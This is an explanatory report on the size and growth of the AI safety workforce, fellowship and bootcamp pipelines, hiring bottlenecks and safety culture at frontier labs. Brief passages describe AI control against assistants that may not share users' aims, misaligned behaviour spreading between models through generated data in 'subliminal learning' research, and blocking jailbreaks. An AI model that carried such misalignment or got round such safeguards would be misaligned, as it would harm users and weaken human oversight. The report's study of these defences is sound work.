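# Recruiting AI safety researchers and building a safety-engineering culture in AI labs

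## The workforce, the labs and the basic terms

AI safety is the field that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People on its technical side study how to train and test these systems, how they work inside, and how to limit what they can do, while people on its non-technical side work on policy, governance and advocacy. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the technical side had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and the non-technical side about 500. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, are far larger. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026).

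This raises two practical questions. The first is who should come into safety research, by what route, and whether the field is short of newcomers, experienced people or jobs. The second is how people behave inside the labs. Former employees have complained of a reckless culture there, according to a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The questions are connected because the labs employ many of the researchers, and because research results protect people only once the engineers who train and release models act on them.

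### Alignment, control and capabilities

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, an office worker might ask an AI assistant to clear her inbox, expecting it to archive the newsletters and keep a client's contract. If the assistant deletes every message, it has followed her instruction literally but hasn't done what she wanted. Alignment researchers look for ways to train models to act as intended and to check that they do.

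Control researchers make the more pessimistic assumption that the assistant may not share its users' aims and that nobody can be sure whether it does. They ask how to limit the harm it can do despite this uncertainty. A company practises a simple form of control when it lets an assistant draft payments but has a member of staff approve each one before any money moves.

Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. For example, it might turn an assistant that can book a single flight into one that can arrange a two-week trip across four countries.

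The line between safety research and other AI work is blurry. An assistant that understands what people mean is both safer and easier to sell, and some of the same training methods serve both goals. Reasonable people can classify the same researcher's job differently, which makes safety researchers much harder to count.

### Safety engineering and safety culture

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding hazards in a system before it runs and arranging people, rules and machinery to contain them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, brought the separate term "safety culture" into use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. In 1991 its advisory group defined safety culture roughly as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the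 attention their significance warrants.

That wording covers both the organisation and the individual, so a plant with conscientious operators would still fail it if management punished delay. "Overriding" means that safety takes priority when it conflicts with the schedule. The attention must match the significance of the issue, so minor issues can receive less.

A hypothetical case shows the difference between safety engineering and safety culture. A lab runs an agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a computer over many steps, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet. The isolation and the alarm that sounds if the agent tries to connect outward are safety engineering. The evening before a launch, a junior engineer notices a gap in the isolation. Whether she stops the run depends on culture, that is, on what happened to the last person who stopped one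 and whether her manager will accept a lost day. A lab can probably install the safeguards in months. The habits take longer to build and are harder to measure, but the safeguards deteriorate if nobody has the habit of checking them.

### How a frontier lab divides its work

In pre-training, engineers train a very large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, which gives the model most of its general knowledge. In post-training, other teams make the model useful by training it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a constructed environment and receives a reward when it succeeds. Building these environments has become a specialty. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found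 that Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds training environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another that builds highly realistic environments for long tasks.

Product teams turn the model into a chat assistant or a coding tool. Security teams protect the lab's systems and the model's weights, the numbers in the trained network, from theft and tampering. Alignment researchers study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended, and try out training methods to make this more likely. Other teams test models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Their results matter most where a lab has a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each level requires.

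Each lab draws these boundaries slightly differently. They are hardest to draw in post-training, where the same training run is used to make the model both more capable and better behaved.

Many lab employees do none of these technical jobs. Denain and Hutcheson collected vacancies in early March 2026 and found that sales and related roles made up 31% of those at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before. Research roles made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They warn that vacancies are an imperfect guide to existing staff, since one advertisement may produce ten hires or none. Even so, a large part of a frontier lab now does the same work as an ordinary software company, including looking after customers.

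### From non-profits to lab teams

Safety research began outside the companies. The oldest organisations on McAleese's list are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2000), a Californian non-profit that worked on the theory of rational agents, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2005) at Oxford University. He lists the technical work of both as having ended in 2024. University groups followed in the 2010s, among them the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which he dates to 2016, the same year as OpenAI. By then machine learning had advanced far enough for researchers to test safety ideas on working systems, and the labs had the best systems. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together showed how to train a system from people's comparisons of its behaviour, a forerunner of the methods that post-training teams now use on commercial models. OpenAI later set up a dedicated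 Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused lab. Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, according to the investor-research site Contrary Research. In Olson's account, Dario complained that OpenAI had become too commercial. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and the company still had only about 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express's *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, gives that purpose as "the responsible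 development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's workforce grew more than a hundredfold between April 2022 and September 2026. By any published estimate, most of the new employees cannot have been safety researchers. The company now does a great deal of capabilities work, so people who join it to work on safety work alongside many colleagues who do not.

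### McAleese's count

McAleese's method is simple enough for a reader to repeat. He listed every organisation he could find that works on AI safety, along with its founding year. He then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its FTEs. He counted 70 technical organisations, of which 67 were still active and had 604 FTEs in total, and 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs. When he plotted the totals for each year from 2010 to 2025, an exponential curve best fitted the technical totals and a straight line best fitted the non-technical ones.

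His 2022 count is directly comparable. Technical staff doubled in the three years after it, a compound growth rate of about 26% a year.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the counts | Yearly growth from the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | about 300 | about 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | about 100 | about 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 40% | none given |

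The last two columns disagree, especially in the non-technical row, because of how McAleese estimated past staffing. He gave each organisation its 2025 staff count for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, has 30 safety FTEs in his table, so his graph shows 30 people doing safety research there in 2010. Inflating the early years flattens the curve and lowers the growth rate. A straight line also adds a fixed number of people each year, so its "30%" can only be some sort of average. A commenter who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then worked on what he would have called existential-risk research, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested that it would be more realistic to start each organisation at one FTE and add staff steadily, as he had done in 2022.

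The comparison between the two counts probably overstates growth, because McAleese searched harder the second time. His 2025 table has 39 technical organisations founded in 2022 or earlier, but his 2022 list had only about 20. Some of the doubling therefore comes from finding people who were already working in the field. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and reasoned that the present figure must also be too low, perhaps by 50 to 100%. That would mean there were between 900 and 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025.

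Other critics objected to the definition. McAleese counted the staff of safety organisations, but plenty of safety work happens elsewhere, especially in universities, where a researcher may spend half her time on alignment and call herself a language-model researcher. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese listed ten, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. McAleese conceded the general point. Some of his figures are also too high. He lists 25 non-technical FTEs at Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

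McAleese's figures for the labs are his weakest. He estimates 40 safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, inferred mainly from published research agendas and papers, and he counts only teams that work on safety full time. He accepts that these figures may be too low, and they are far below the other public estimate. When the labs declined to give Olson any staff figures, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people in safety-related jobs. It identified 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. McAleese's total for the first three is 85, and he has no estimate for xAI. Most of the difference must come from definitions, because Glass.ai also counted security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and people who look for software flaws in return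 for a bounty.

These estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Dedicated technical safety staff numbered between several hundred and a little over a thousand in 2025, and the field has been growing by roughly a fifth to a quarter each year. The non-technical growth figure is much less reliable, although McAleese offers some outside support for a steep rise by noting that the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" went from 45 in 2022 to more than 300.

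Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. Extending the technical growth rates by a year gives roughly 730 to 760 FTEs, but this extrapolation has all the faults described above. We also can't tell from the count alone whether the field is too small. One commenter compared it with the hundreds of thousands of people in jobs related to climate change. McAleese preferred to compare it with single technical projects, such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and argued that a few thousand focused people can solve a major problem. By his own argument, the field was still several times too small, though he got the comparison figures from ChatGPT, so they are only indicative.

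### Why there is no good ratio of safety to capabilities staff

Advocates of more safety research often quote the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. An early version came from Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who wrote in 2022 that about 100 researchers worked on AI safety and more than 100,000 on capabilities. McAleese's figure for capabilities was far lower because he counted only researchers who advance the state of the art. Both figures are defensible, but they count different groups, so the ratio changes greatly depending on which one a writer uses.

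Olson's numbers look firmer, but the safety share they imply depends on which staff are counted in the total. The four labs employed more than 11,000 people, of whom 373 safety staff make up 3.4%. That total includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If researchers made up a tenth of lab staff, close to their share of the vacancies that Denain and Hutcheson found, there would be about 1,100 of them, and the 373 would look like a third of the research effort. That figure would be just as misleading, since many of the 373 are not researchers and many of the engineers who make models more capable do not have "research" in their job titles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates of safety staff were too low, and Anthropic added that safety was embedded across its main teams. None of them supplied a better figure, so outsiders cannot check the objection.

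Counting publications may not solve the problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure safety's share of what the companies publish, but it opens with a warning that this share may not reflect what really matters. One reason, according to a commenter on the analysis, is that the labs keep most of their work on language-model capabilities secret but publish safety research freely, so safety's share of the papers will tend to exceed its share of the work. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of natural science, which lowers its percentage for reasons unrelated to safety.

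Growth rates have the same problem. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the capabilities field is growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. He may well be right that safety is falling behind, but he based his estimate partly on the growth in OpenAI's total staff since 2021, much of which was probably in sales and support.

There is no defensible estimate of the capabilities workforce, and we can say with confidence only that dedicated safety staff are a small minority at the labs. Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of effort. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of output,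 but a lab in that position can expand its capabilities or safety work without hiring anyone, and the ratio of safety to capabilities staff would not reflect the change.

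## The case for training more researchers

A few hundred to a thousand technical researchers can't cover every problem in alignment and control, and the case for training more starts with the problems that hardly anyone is working on. A newcomer to a small field may be among the first people to try her problem, whereas in a crowded field she would mostly do work that somebody else would have done a little later. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, describes the area as "highly neglected overall" and reports a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers.

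Some of the gaps are in theory. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small research group, launched a non-profit called Sequent in June 2026 and soon renamed it Resolution. In *Sequent scale and automation*, the founders argue that safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that no large organisation focuses on alignment theory. They were recruiting for such an organisation, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but they give concrete examples of it.

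Debate, for example, is a proposed way of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that won. A game theorist can study whether honesty is the best strategy in this game. But that strategy is useless if no practical training run reaches it, so someone who studies how neural networks learn has to examine whether training does. According to Resolution, theorists have proved guarantees of this general kind for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. The problem needs people from several branches of mathematics and computer science, most of whom currently work on something else.

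Short training programmes can work because newcomers don't need a five-year doctorate before they can contribute. The best evidence comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outsiders do research for four months under the company's staff. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and reports successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. One group of fellows studied "subliminal learning". They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, trained a second model on the numbers, and found that it came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, though only between models built on the same base model. Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks.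 Anthropic describes this work as a key component of the safeguards it later deployed.

Anthropic chose these examples, and its mentors pitch the project ideas. The examples show that able newcomers can carry out a good idea within months, which takes less skill than finding one. This difference matters more now that AI models write most of the code at a lab like Anthropic. If models can also run the experiments, the field may have less use for people who mainly carry out others' ideas. Resolution argues that models still lack the judgment to know which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that people acquire it through long experience and intensive mentorship. That is a good reason to start training people early, though it also suggests that twelve weeks may not be enough.

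### From a first course to a first job

Programmes now exist for each stage of the move into safety research. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts them into a grid by the applicant's readiness and track (technical, policy or generalist). MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program are at the top of the technical column. A physicist who can program but has never trained a neural network would start lower in that column.

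She would probably begin with an introductory course, to learn the main arguments and find out whether the work interests her. BlueDot Impact, one of the main providers, was taking applications in autumn 2026 for its AGI Strategy and Frontier AI Governance courses, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory for people outside the usual academic and lab hiring routes.

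The next step is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a technical bootcamp that teaches engineering skills in person in London for four to five weeks. Its ninth course runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026. Larkin reports that ARENA covers travel, visas, accommodation and meals, and that applicants need Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA also publishes its whole curriculum, so our physicist can work through it at home if she doesn't get a place.

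She might then try research without leaving her job, through a part-time, remote programme such as SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), where a mentor supervises a project for several months. She would find out whether she likes research and finish with a piece of work that other programmes can judge.

A full-time fellowship is the largest step. MATS, a non-profit based in Berkeley and London, runs the best-known one. Its next programme lasts twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. Its summer 2026 programme was its biggest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

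Applicants to MATS first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy, and then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a particular research agenda. Depending on the stream, they may face interviews, coding assessments, work tests or writing samples, and MATS may contact their references. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, including 13 hours on forms for individual streams.

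Mentors usually meet each fellow for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who tracks the project's progress and helps when it is stuck. Fellows generally write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. In the "megastream", which pools mentors from several organisations, dozens of researchers pitch projects in the opening week. Fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences, and the person who pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor.

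Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a paper, so fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, with a higher stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS reports that more than 80% of those who apply get one. After that, fellows might join a lab or a non-profit, or found their own organisation.

The Anthropic Fellows Program differs in that the mentors' employer is also a likely future employer. Anthropic advertised pay of $3,850 a week for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to full-time safety jobs at the company. However, some places are no longer for safety research. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists five workstreams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, which can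 serve capabilities work just as well.

Our physicist could therefore go from bootcamp to the end of a fellowship in about four months of full-time work, though the elapsed time would be longer. MATS closed applications for January 2027 on 6 September 2026, a month before ARENA's ninth course began, so applicants who wanted to list that course would have to wait for a later round. MATS has moved to three fellowships a year, which should shorten such gaps.

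A shortage of mentors hasn't stopped MATS from growing so far. MATS's *Summer 2022* records 31 fellows and seven mentors, or more than four fellows per mentor. By 2026 there was nearly one mentor per fellow. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that summer and 57 did. But supervising a twelve-week project for an hour or two a week is a much smaller commitment than managing a junior employee, so we can't infer much from these numbers about how many newcomers the field's employers could take on.

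### Bringing in established specialists

Some organisations skip most of these steps and hire people who are already experts in another subject. Resolution's research leadership includes Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply his field to alignment. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. One of its advertised jobs, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, is open to people with doctorates in subjects such as philosophy, psychology or mathematics. Applicants who have not worked on alignment before can instead explain clearly why they are changing direction.

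Resolution's approach is to redirect researchers by recruiting them, and it has announced no retraining course. Its founders don't currently plan to recruit or develop people who still need substantial mentorship, and they concede that competing for experienced researchers may reduce the opportunities for beginners. Resolution also has a lot of money to compete with. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million from a large philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

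Senior security professionals have their own paid fellowship, M3, which Larkin added to her directory in autumn 2026. MATS welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning, and the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, looks for fellows at MATS with a strong mathematical background.

The argument for such schemes is that a mathematician or a security engineer has already done the slow part of her training. She still needs to learn which problems matter and how current models work, but that may well take only months. However, the published evidence is mostly individual careers like Murfet's, and we don't know how many specialists tried the same move and gave up.

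### How many people get in

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reports that many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026. Her source for the acceptance rate is her own research, which she hadn't yet published, and she gives no source or method for the number of fellows. She had been around the field for only four months when she wrote this, and she invites readers to correct her.

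Other figures support the acceptance rate for only some programmes. Larkin cites a May 2026 guide that estimates acceptance rates of around 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, closer to 20% for part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program (from more than 2,000 applications). MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.5%. That count comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that looks like an internal working paper and is hosted outside MATS's website.

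The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows is harder to check. Three MATS programmes as large as the summer one would supply 360 people a year, and Anthropic has had a little over 200 fellows in more than a year and a half, so most of the total would have to come from smaller programmes. Someone who completes two programmes in one year may also be counted twice. Zurek separately guesses that policy and governance fellowships produce mid-hundreds of fellows each year, but she doesn't say whether the larger estimate includes them. If the larger estimate is roughly right, the programmes produce more than three times as many people in a year as McAleese counted in the whole technical field in 2025.

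Admissions staff probably can't reliably pick out the best applicants, so low acceptance rates may exclude some of them. *MATS fellow selection* compares what MATS knew about applicants with the ratings that mentors later gave them. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with the mentors' ratings. Everything in the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts.

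These results make selection look worse than it is, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Height is similarly a poor guide to who plays best among professional basketball players, since all of them are tall. The same analysis found that MATS's overall application score did separate weak candidates from plausible ones, and that mentors almost never ranked the people at the bottom of the final round. MATS seems able to screen out clearly unsuitable applicants but not to rank the good ones with much confidence. Many of those it rejects are therefore probably about as promising as those it admits, and I think this is the strongest practical argument for more places.

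Zurek adds that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Their staff presumably think the remaining applicants aren't good enough, but with selection this noisy, some of them would have done well. She suggests some easy remedies. A programme could tell applicants it narrowly rejected how close they came, send them a list of similar programmes, or pass them straight to the interview stage of another one.

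### What alumni go on to do

The programmes publish encouraging figures about their alumni. The definitions and dates differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Programme and source | Who it covers | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 advertisement | Alumni among 446 fellows to date | Works directly in AI safety or security | about 80% |
| MATS, winter 2027 advertisement | Alumni who finished before 2026 | Works in AI safety or security | 75% |
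| Anthropic Fellows | Past cohorts | Joined Anthropic full time to work on safety | over 35% |
| Anthropic Fellows | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Published work from the fellowship | over 65% |

MATS doesn't give a response rate in either advertisement or explain how it treated alumni it couldn't trace. The fall from 80% to 75% may reflect a harder job market or a different mix of cohorts.

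In October 2024, MATS published a survey of alumni who had finished before the winter 2023–24 programme. Of those who responded, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Three alumni described their current work as AI capabilities, though two of them answered too late for the main statistics. A further survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, according to a companion page to the unsigned MATS analysis. That is 28% of the 446 fellows in the summer 2026 advertisement, but the true response rate was probably somewhat higher because some of the 446 may have joined after the survey. According to the companion page, responding was voluntary, and engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented.

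Even a complete survey wouldn't show that the programmes caused these careers. MATS accepts roughly one applicant in eighteen, and its applicants are willing to spend many hours applying. Plenty of them would have entered the field anyway, through another fellowship, a doctorate or a direct application to a lab. To measure the programme's effect, we would need to compare alumni with similar people who didn't attend, and none of the published figures includes such a group. Alumni can say how much they think a fellowship helped, but they can't know what career they would have had without it.

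Several programmes can also take credit for the same researcher. If our physicist takes a BlueDot course, attends ARENA, does a SPAR project and then completes MATS, all four can truthfully count her as a success, although the field has gained only one researcher.

### The cost of one more researcher

A funder who wants to enlarge the field should care about the people who enter because of a programme. The calculation is short:

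cost per additional researcher = total programme cost ÷ (number of participants × rise in the probability of working in the field)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a programme spends $6 million training 100 fellows, at $60,000 each. Afterwards 80 of them work in the field, but 50 would have done so without the programme. It has therefore added 30 researchers, at $200,000 each. Dividing the $6 million by all 80 would give $75,000, which is far too low.

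The 80% is at least something that a programme can observe. The 50% is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share who would have entered anyway | Researchers added | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | $100,000 |
| 35% | 45 | $133,000 |
| 50% | 30 | $200,000 |
| 65% | 15 | $400,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $1,200,000 |

Underestimating the share distorts the cost more than overestimating it does. If the true share is 35%, the cost falls by a third, but if it is 65%, the cost doubles. At 80% the programme adds nobody, however impressive its alumni are. Very selective programmes are the most exposed to this problem, because the applicants they prefer tend to have the best alternatives. Zurek makes the related point that a programme has more room to change what fellows do if they are less committed to the field at the start, though they may also be less likely to stay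 in it.

The assumed cost of $60,000 per fellow is realistic for MATS and low for Anthropic. The current MATS stipend is $19,200 for three months, and the full computing allowance for a technical fellow is $48,000, before housing, meals, travel and staff. Anthropic's stipend is about $65,000 over four months and its computing budget about $60,000, for a total of about $125,000. At that cost, the same 30-point rise would work out to about $417,000 per additional researcher.

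Whether $200,000 is a good price depends on what the researcher does next. It is about a year's pay in MATS's own residency for independent researchers, where Larkin lists salaries of $155,000 to $285,000, and would seem low for someone who stays in the field for ten years. The formula leaves out benefits to people who would have entered anyway, such as starting a year earlier or doing better work, but it also omits the mentors' time and the hours that unsuccessful applicants spend. It also assumes that a new entrant doesn't take a job that another capable person would have filled, which is wrong if the field is short of jobs rather than people.

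MATS could replace the guess with a measurement. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list, and because selection among good candidates is noisy, the two groups may be fairly similar. MATS could contact both groups two years later and compare how many work in the field. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second did, the 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which puts the cost in the example between roughly $135,000 and $380,000. The comparison would be imperfect, because the people on the waiting list ranked lower to begin with and some will have joined MATS late or gone to another fellowship. Pooling several cohorts would narrow the range, and the main expense would be tracking down people the programme turned away.

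## The case that experienced researchers and jobs are the shortage

A newly trained researcher adds to the field only if somebody can employ her. Many people who hire for safety organisations think that employing new researchers has become harder than training them. In their view, the field has plenty of able newcomers but too few experienced researchers to supervise them, and too few managers, senior operations staff and funded posts. If they are right, another fellowship place mainly adds to the number of people competing for jobs, and a funder could do more by paying an experienced person to join the field or stay in it.

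### How supervision limits hiring

A hypothetical non-profit has eight staff, two of whom can supervise research. A junior researcher needs one of them to pick a problem of the right size, check her experiments and notice when a result looks too good to be true. If each supervisor can do this properly for two people, the organisation has room for four juniors. A bad hire takes up one of those places, perhaps for a year, and probably needs more supervision than a good one. The same mistake would hardly affect a company with thousands of employees.

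Employers repeatedly described this problem when MATS Research interviewed them in late 2025. Senior researchers could each mentor only a few people well, even at organisations that had the money to hire more. Employers therefore looked for people who could work independently from the start. To avoid hiring the wrong person, they relied on having worked with a candidate before or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Academic references were little help because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

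A job can stay unfilled even when many people apply. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but usually only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers.

Supervisors also take years to train. Suppose each one takes on two juniors, and one of the two stays in the field and starts supervising after four years. The number of supervisors then doubles every four years, or grows by about 19% a year. If each took on only one junior, with a 50% chance of staying, growth would fall below 11%. These numbers are invented, but the technical side of the field has been growing by 21 to 26% a year, so in both cases supervisors would become scarcer unless some came from elsewhere. Turning juniors away therefore saves an employer time now but makes the shortage worse four years later.

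Money doesn't automatically create jobs either, because someone has to decide which proposals to fund. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They often pass over promising proposals because they don't have time to examine them. Zurek thinks that well over half of the field's philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, which can't support some kinds of project. The shortage of grantmakers may be easing. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over the same period.

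### What employers told the surveys

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted every interview, analysed the answers and wrote the report. MATS chose which organisations to include from its own knowledge of the field, and fewer interviews covered governance than technical work. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", and rarely says how many interviewees held a particular view.

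He divides staff into "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an established research agenda, "connectors", who start new agendas, and "amplifiers", who manage projects and people. Technical employers mostly wanted iterators at the time, but a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. At the frontier labs, the engineers who build safety measures into products usually come from the existing workforce, so these jobs are hard for a former fellow to get.

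80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that they had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. These are not specifically research skills, and some don't take long to acquire. Several respondents thought that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. The shortage is therefore partly of people with a few years of experience, which is much easier to fix than a shortage of people with fifteen years of it.

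BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar needs. The hiring managers mostly wanted people who could lead work without supervision and who cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept a strong record from another field, or even a few impressive projects, in place of long experience. Their organisations had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the pay of large technology companies, so pay must explain some of this shortage, and better-funded employers could presumably attract more of the people they want.

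Zurek found the same difficulty in operations, the work of running an organisation's finances, hiring and contracts. Anecdotally, many such openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. She thinks employers must often choose between committed juniors and experienced people with little interest in AI safety. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise afford. Research managers are also hard to find, although they needn't be outstanding researchers.

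These accounts agree, but they are not independent. Zurek draws heavily on MATS, including Teichman's report, and warns that a few organisations supply most of the published information. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours all train or advise people who want safety jobs, and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course. All of them asked employers, who know which posts they failed to fill but seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. A reader who asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had come true was told that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that they seemed right in direction. Teichman's main finding is somewhat more credible because MATS trains newcomers and so has little to gain from saying that the field can't absorb them.

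### What employers advertised

Job advertisements offer a partial check on the interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies open on 17 June 2026, taken directly from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations. A vacancy counted as open to early-career applicants if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience. Only about four jobs (6%) qualified. Another 32 or so (46%) had explicitly senior titles such as director or chief of staff.

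That leaves nearly half of the vacancies, and most of their titles don't indicate seniority. A job advertised as "research engineer" might well go to someone two years out of university, so 6% is a minimum. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four.

Counting vacancies on a single day also exaggerates the share of senior jobs, because they take longer to fill. Suppose employers advertise equal numbers of junior and senior jobs over a year, but fill the junior ones in four weeks and the senior ones in sixteen. On any day, 80% of the open jobs will be senior. Longer hiring times could explain part of the gap in the June figures, but senior jobs would have to stay open about eight times as long as junior ones to explain all of it. But employers also fill many senior jobs through personal contacts without advertising them, so a count of advertisements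 misses some senior hiring.

Anthropic's vacancies had a nearly identical share of early-career jobs. This is weak evidence about safety work, since most jobs there are in other areas, and plenty of ordinary companies may also prefer experienced staff. The snapshot does show that employers' complaints match their job advertisements, but not how many juniors they would hire if they had more supervisors.

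### New posts and new fellows

A rough calculation shows how crowded the field may be. If McAleese's 1,100 full-time equivalents grow by 25% in a year, the field adds 275 posts. Dividing Zurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026 by that number gives:

2,000 ÷ 275 = 7.3

2,500 ÷ 275 = 9.1

This means there are seven to nine fellows for each new post. It is a worst case because the calculation leaves out several things that would improve a fellow's chances. The table starts from the middle of Zurek's range and adds these one at a time. The adjustment sizes are invented.

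| Change, added to those above it | People looking | Posts available | People per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,250 | 275 | 8.2 |
| One fellowship in five goes to someone already counted that year | 1,800 | 275 | 6.5 |
| 30% of the fellows return to a degree or an earlier job | 1,260 | 275 | 4.6 |
| The true number of existing posts is 1,650, not 1,100 | 1,260 | 413 | 3.1 |
| One existing post in ten falls vacant | 1,260 | 578 | 2.2 |
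| Fellows found 30 extra organisations with three posts each | 1,260 | 668 | 1.9 |

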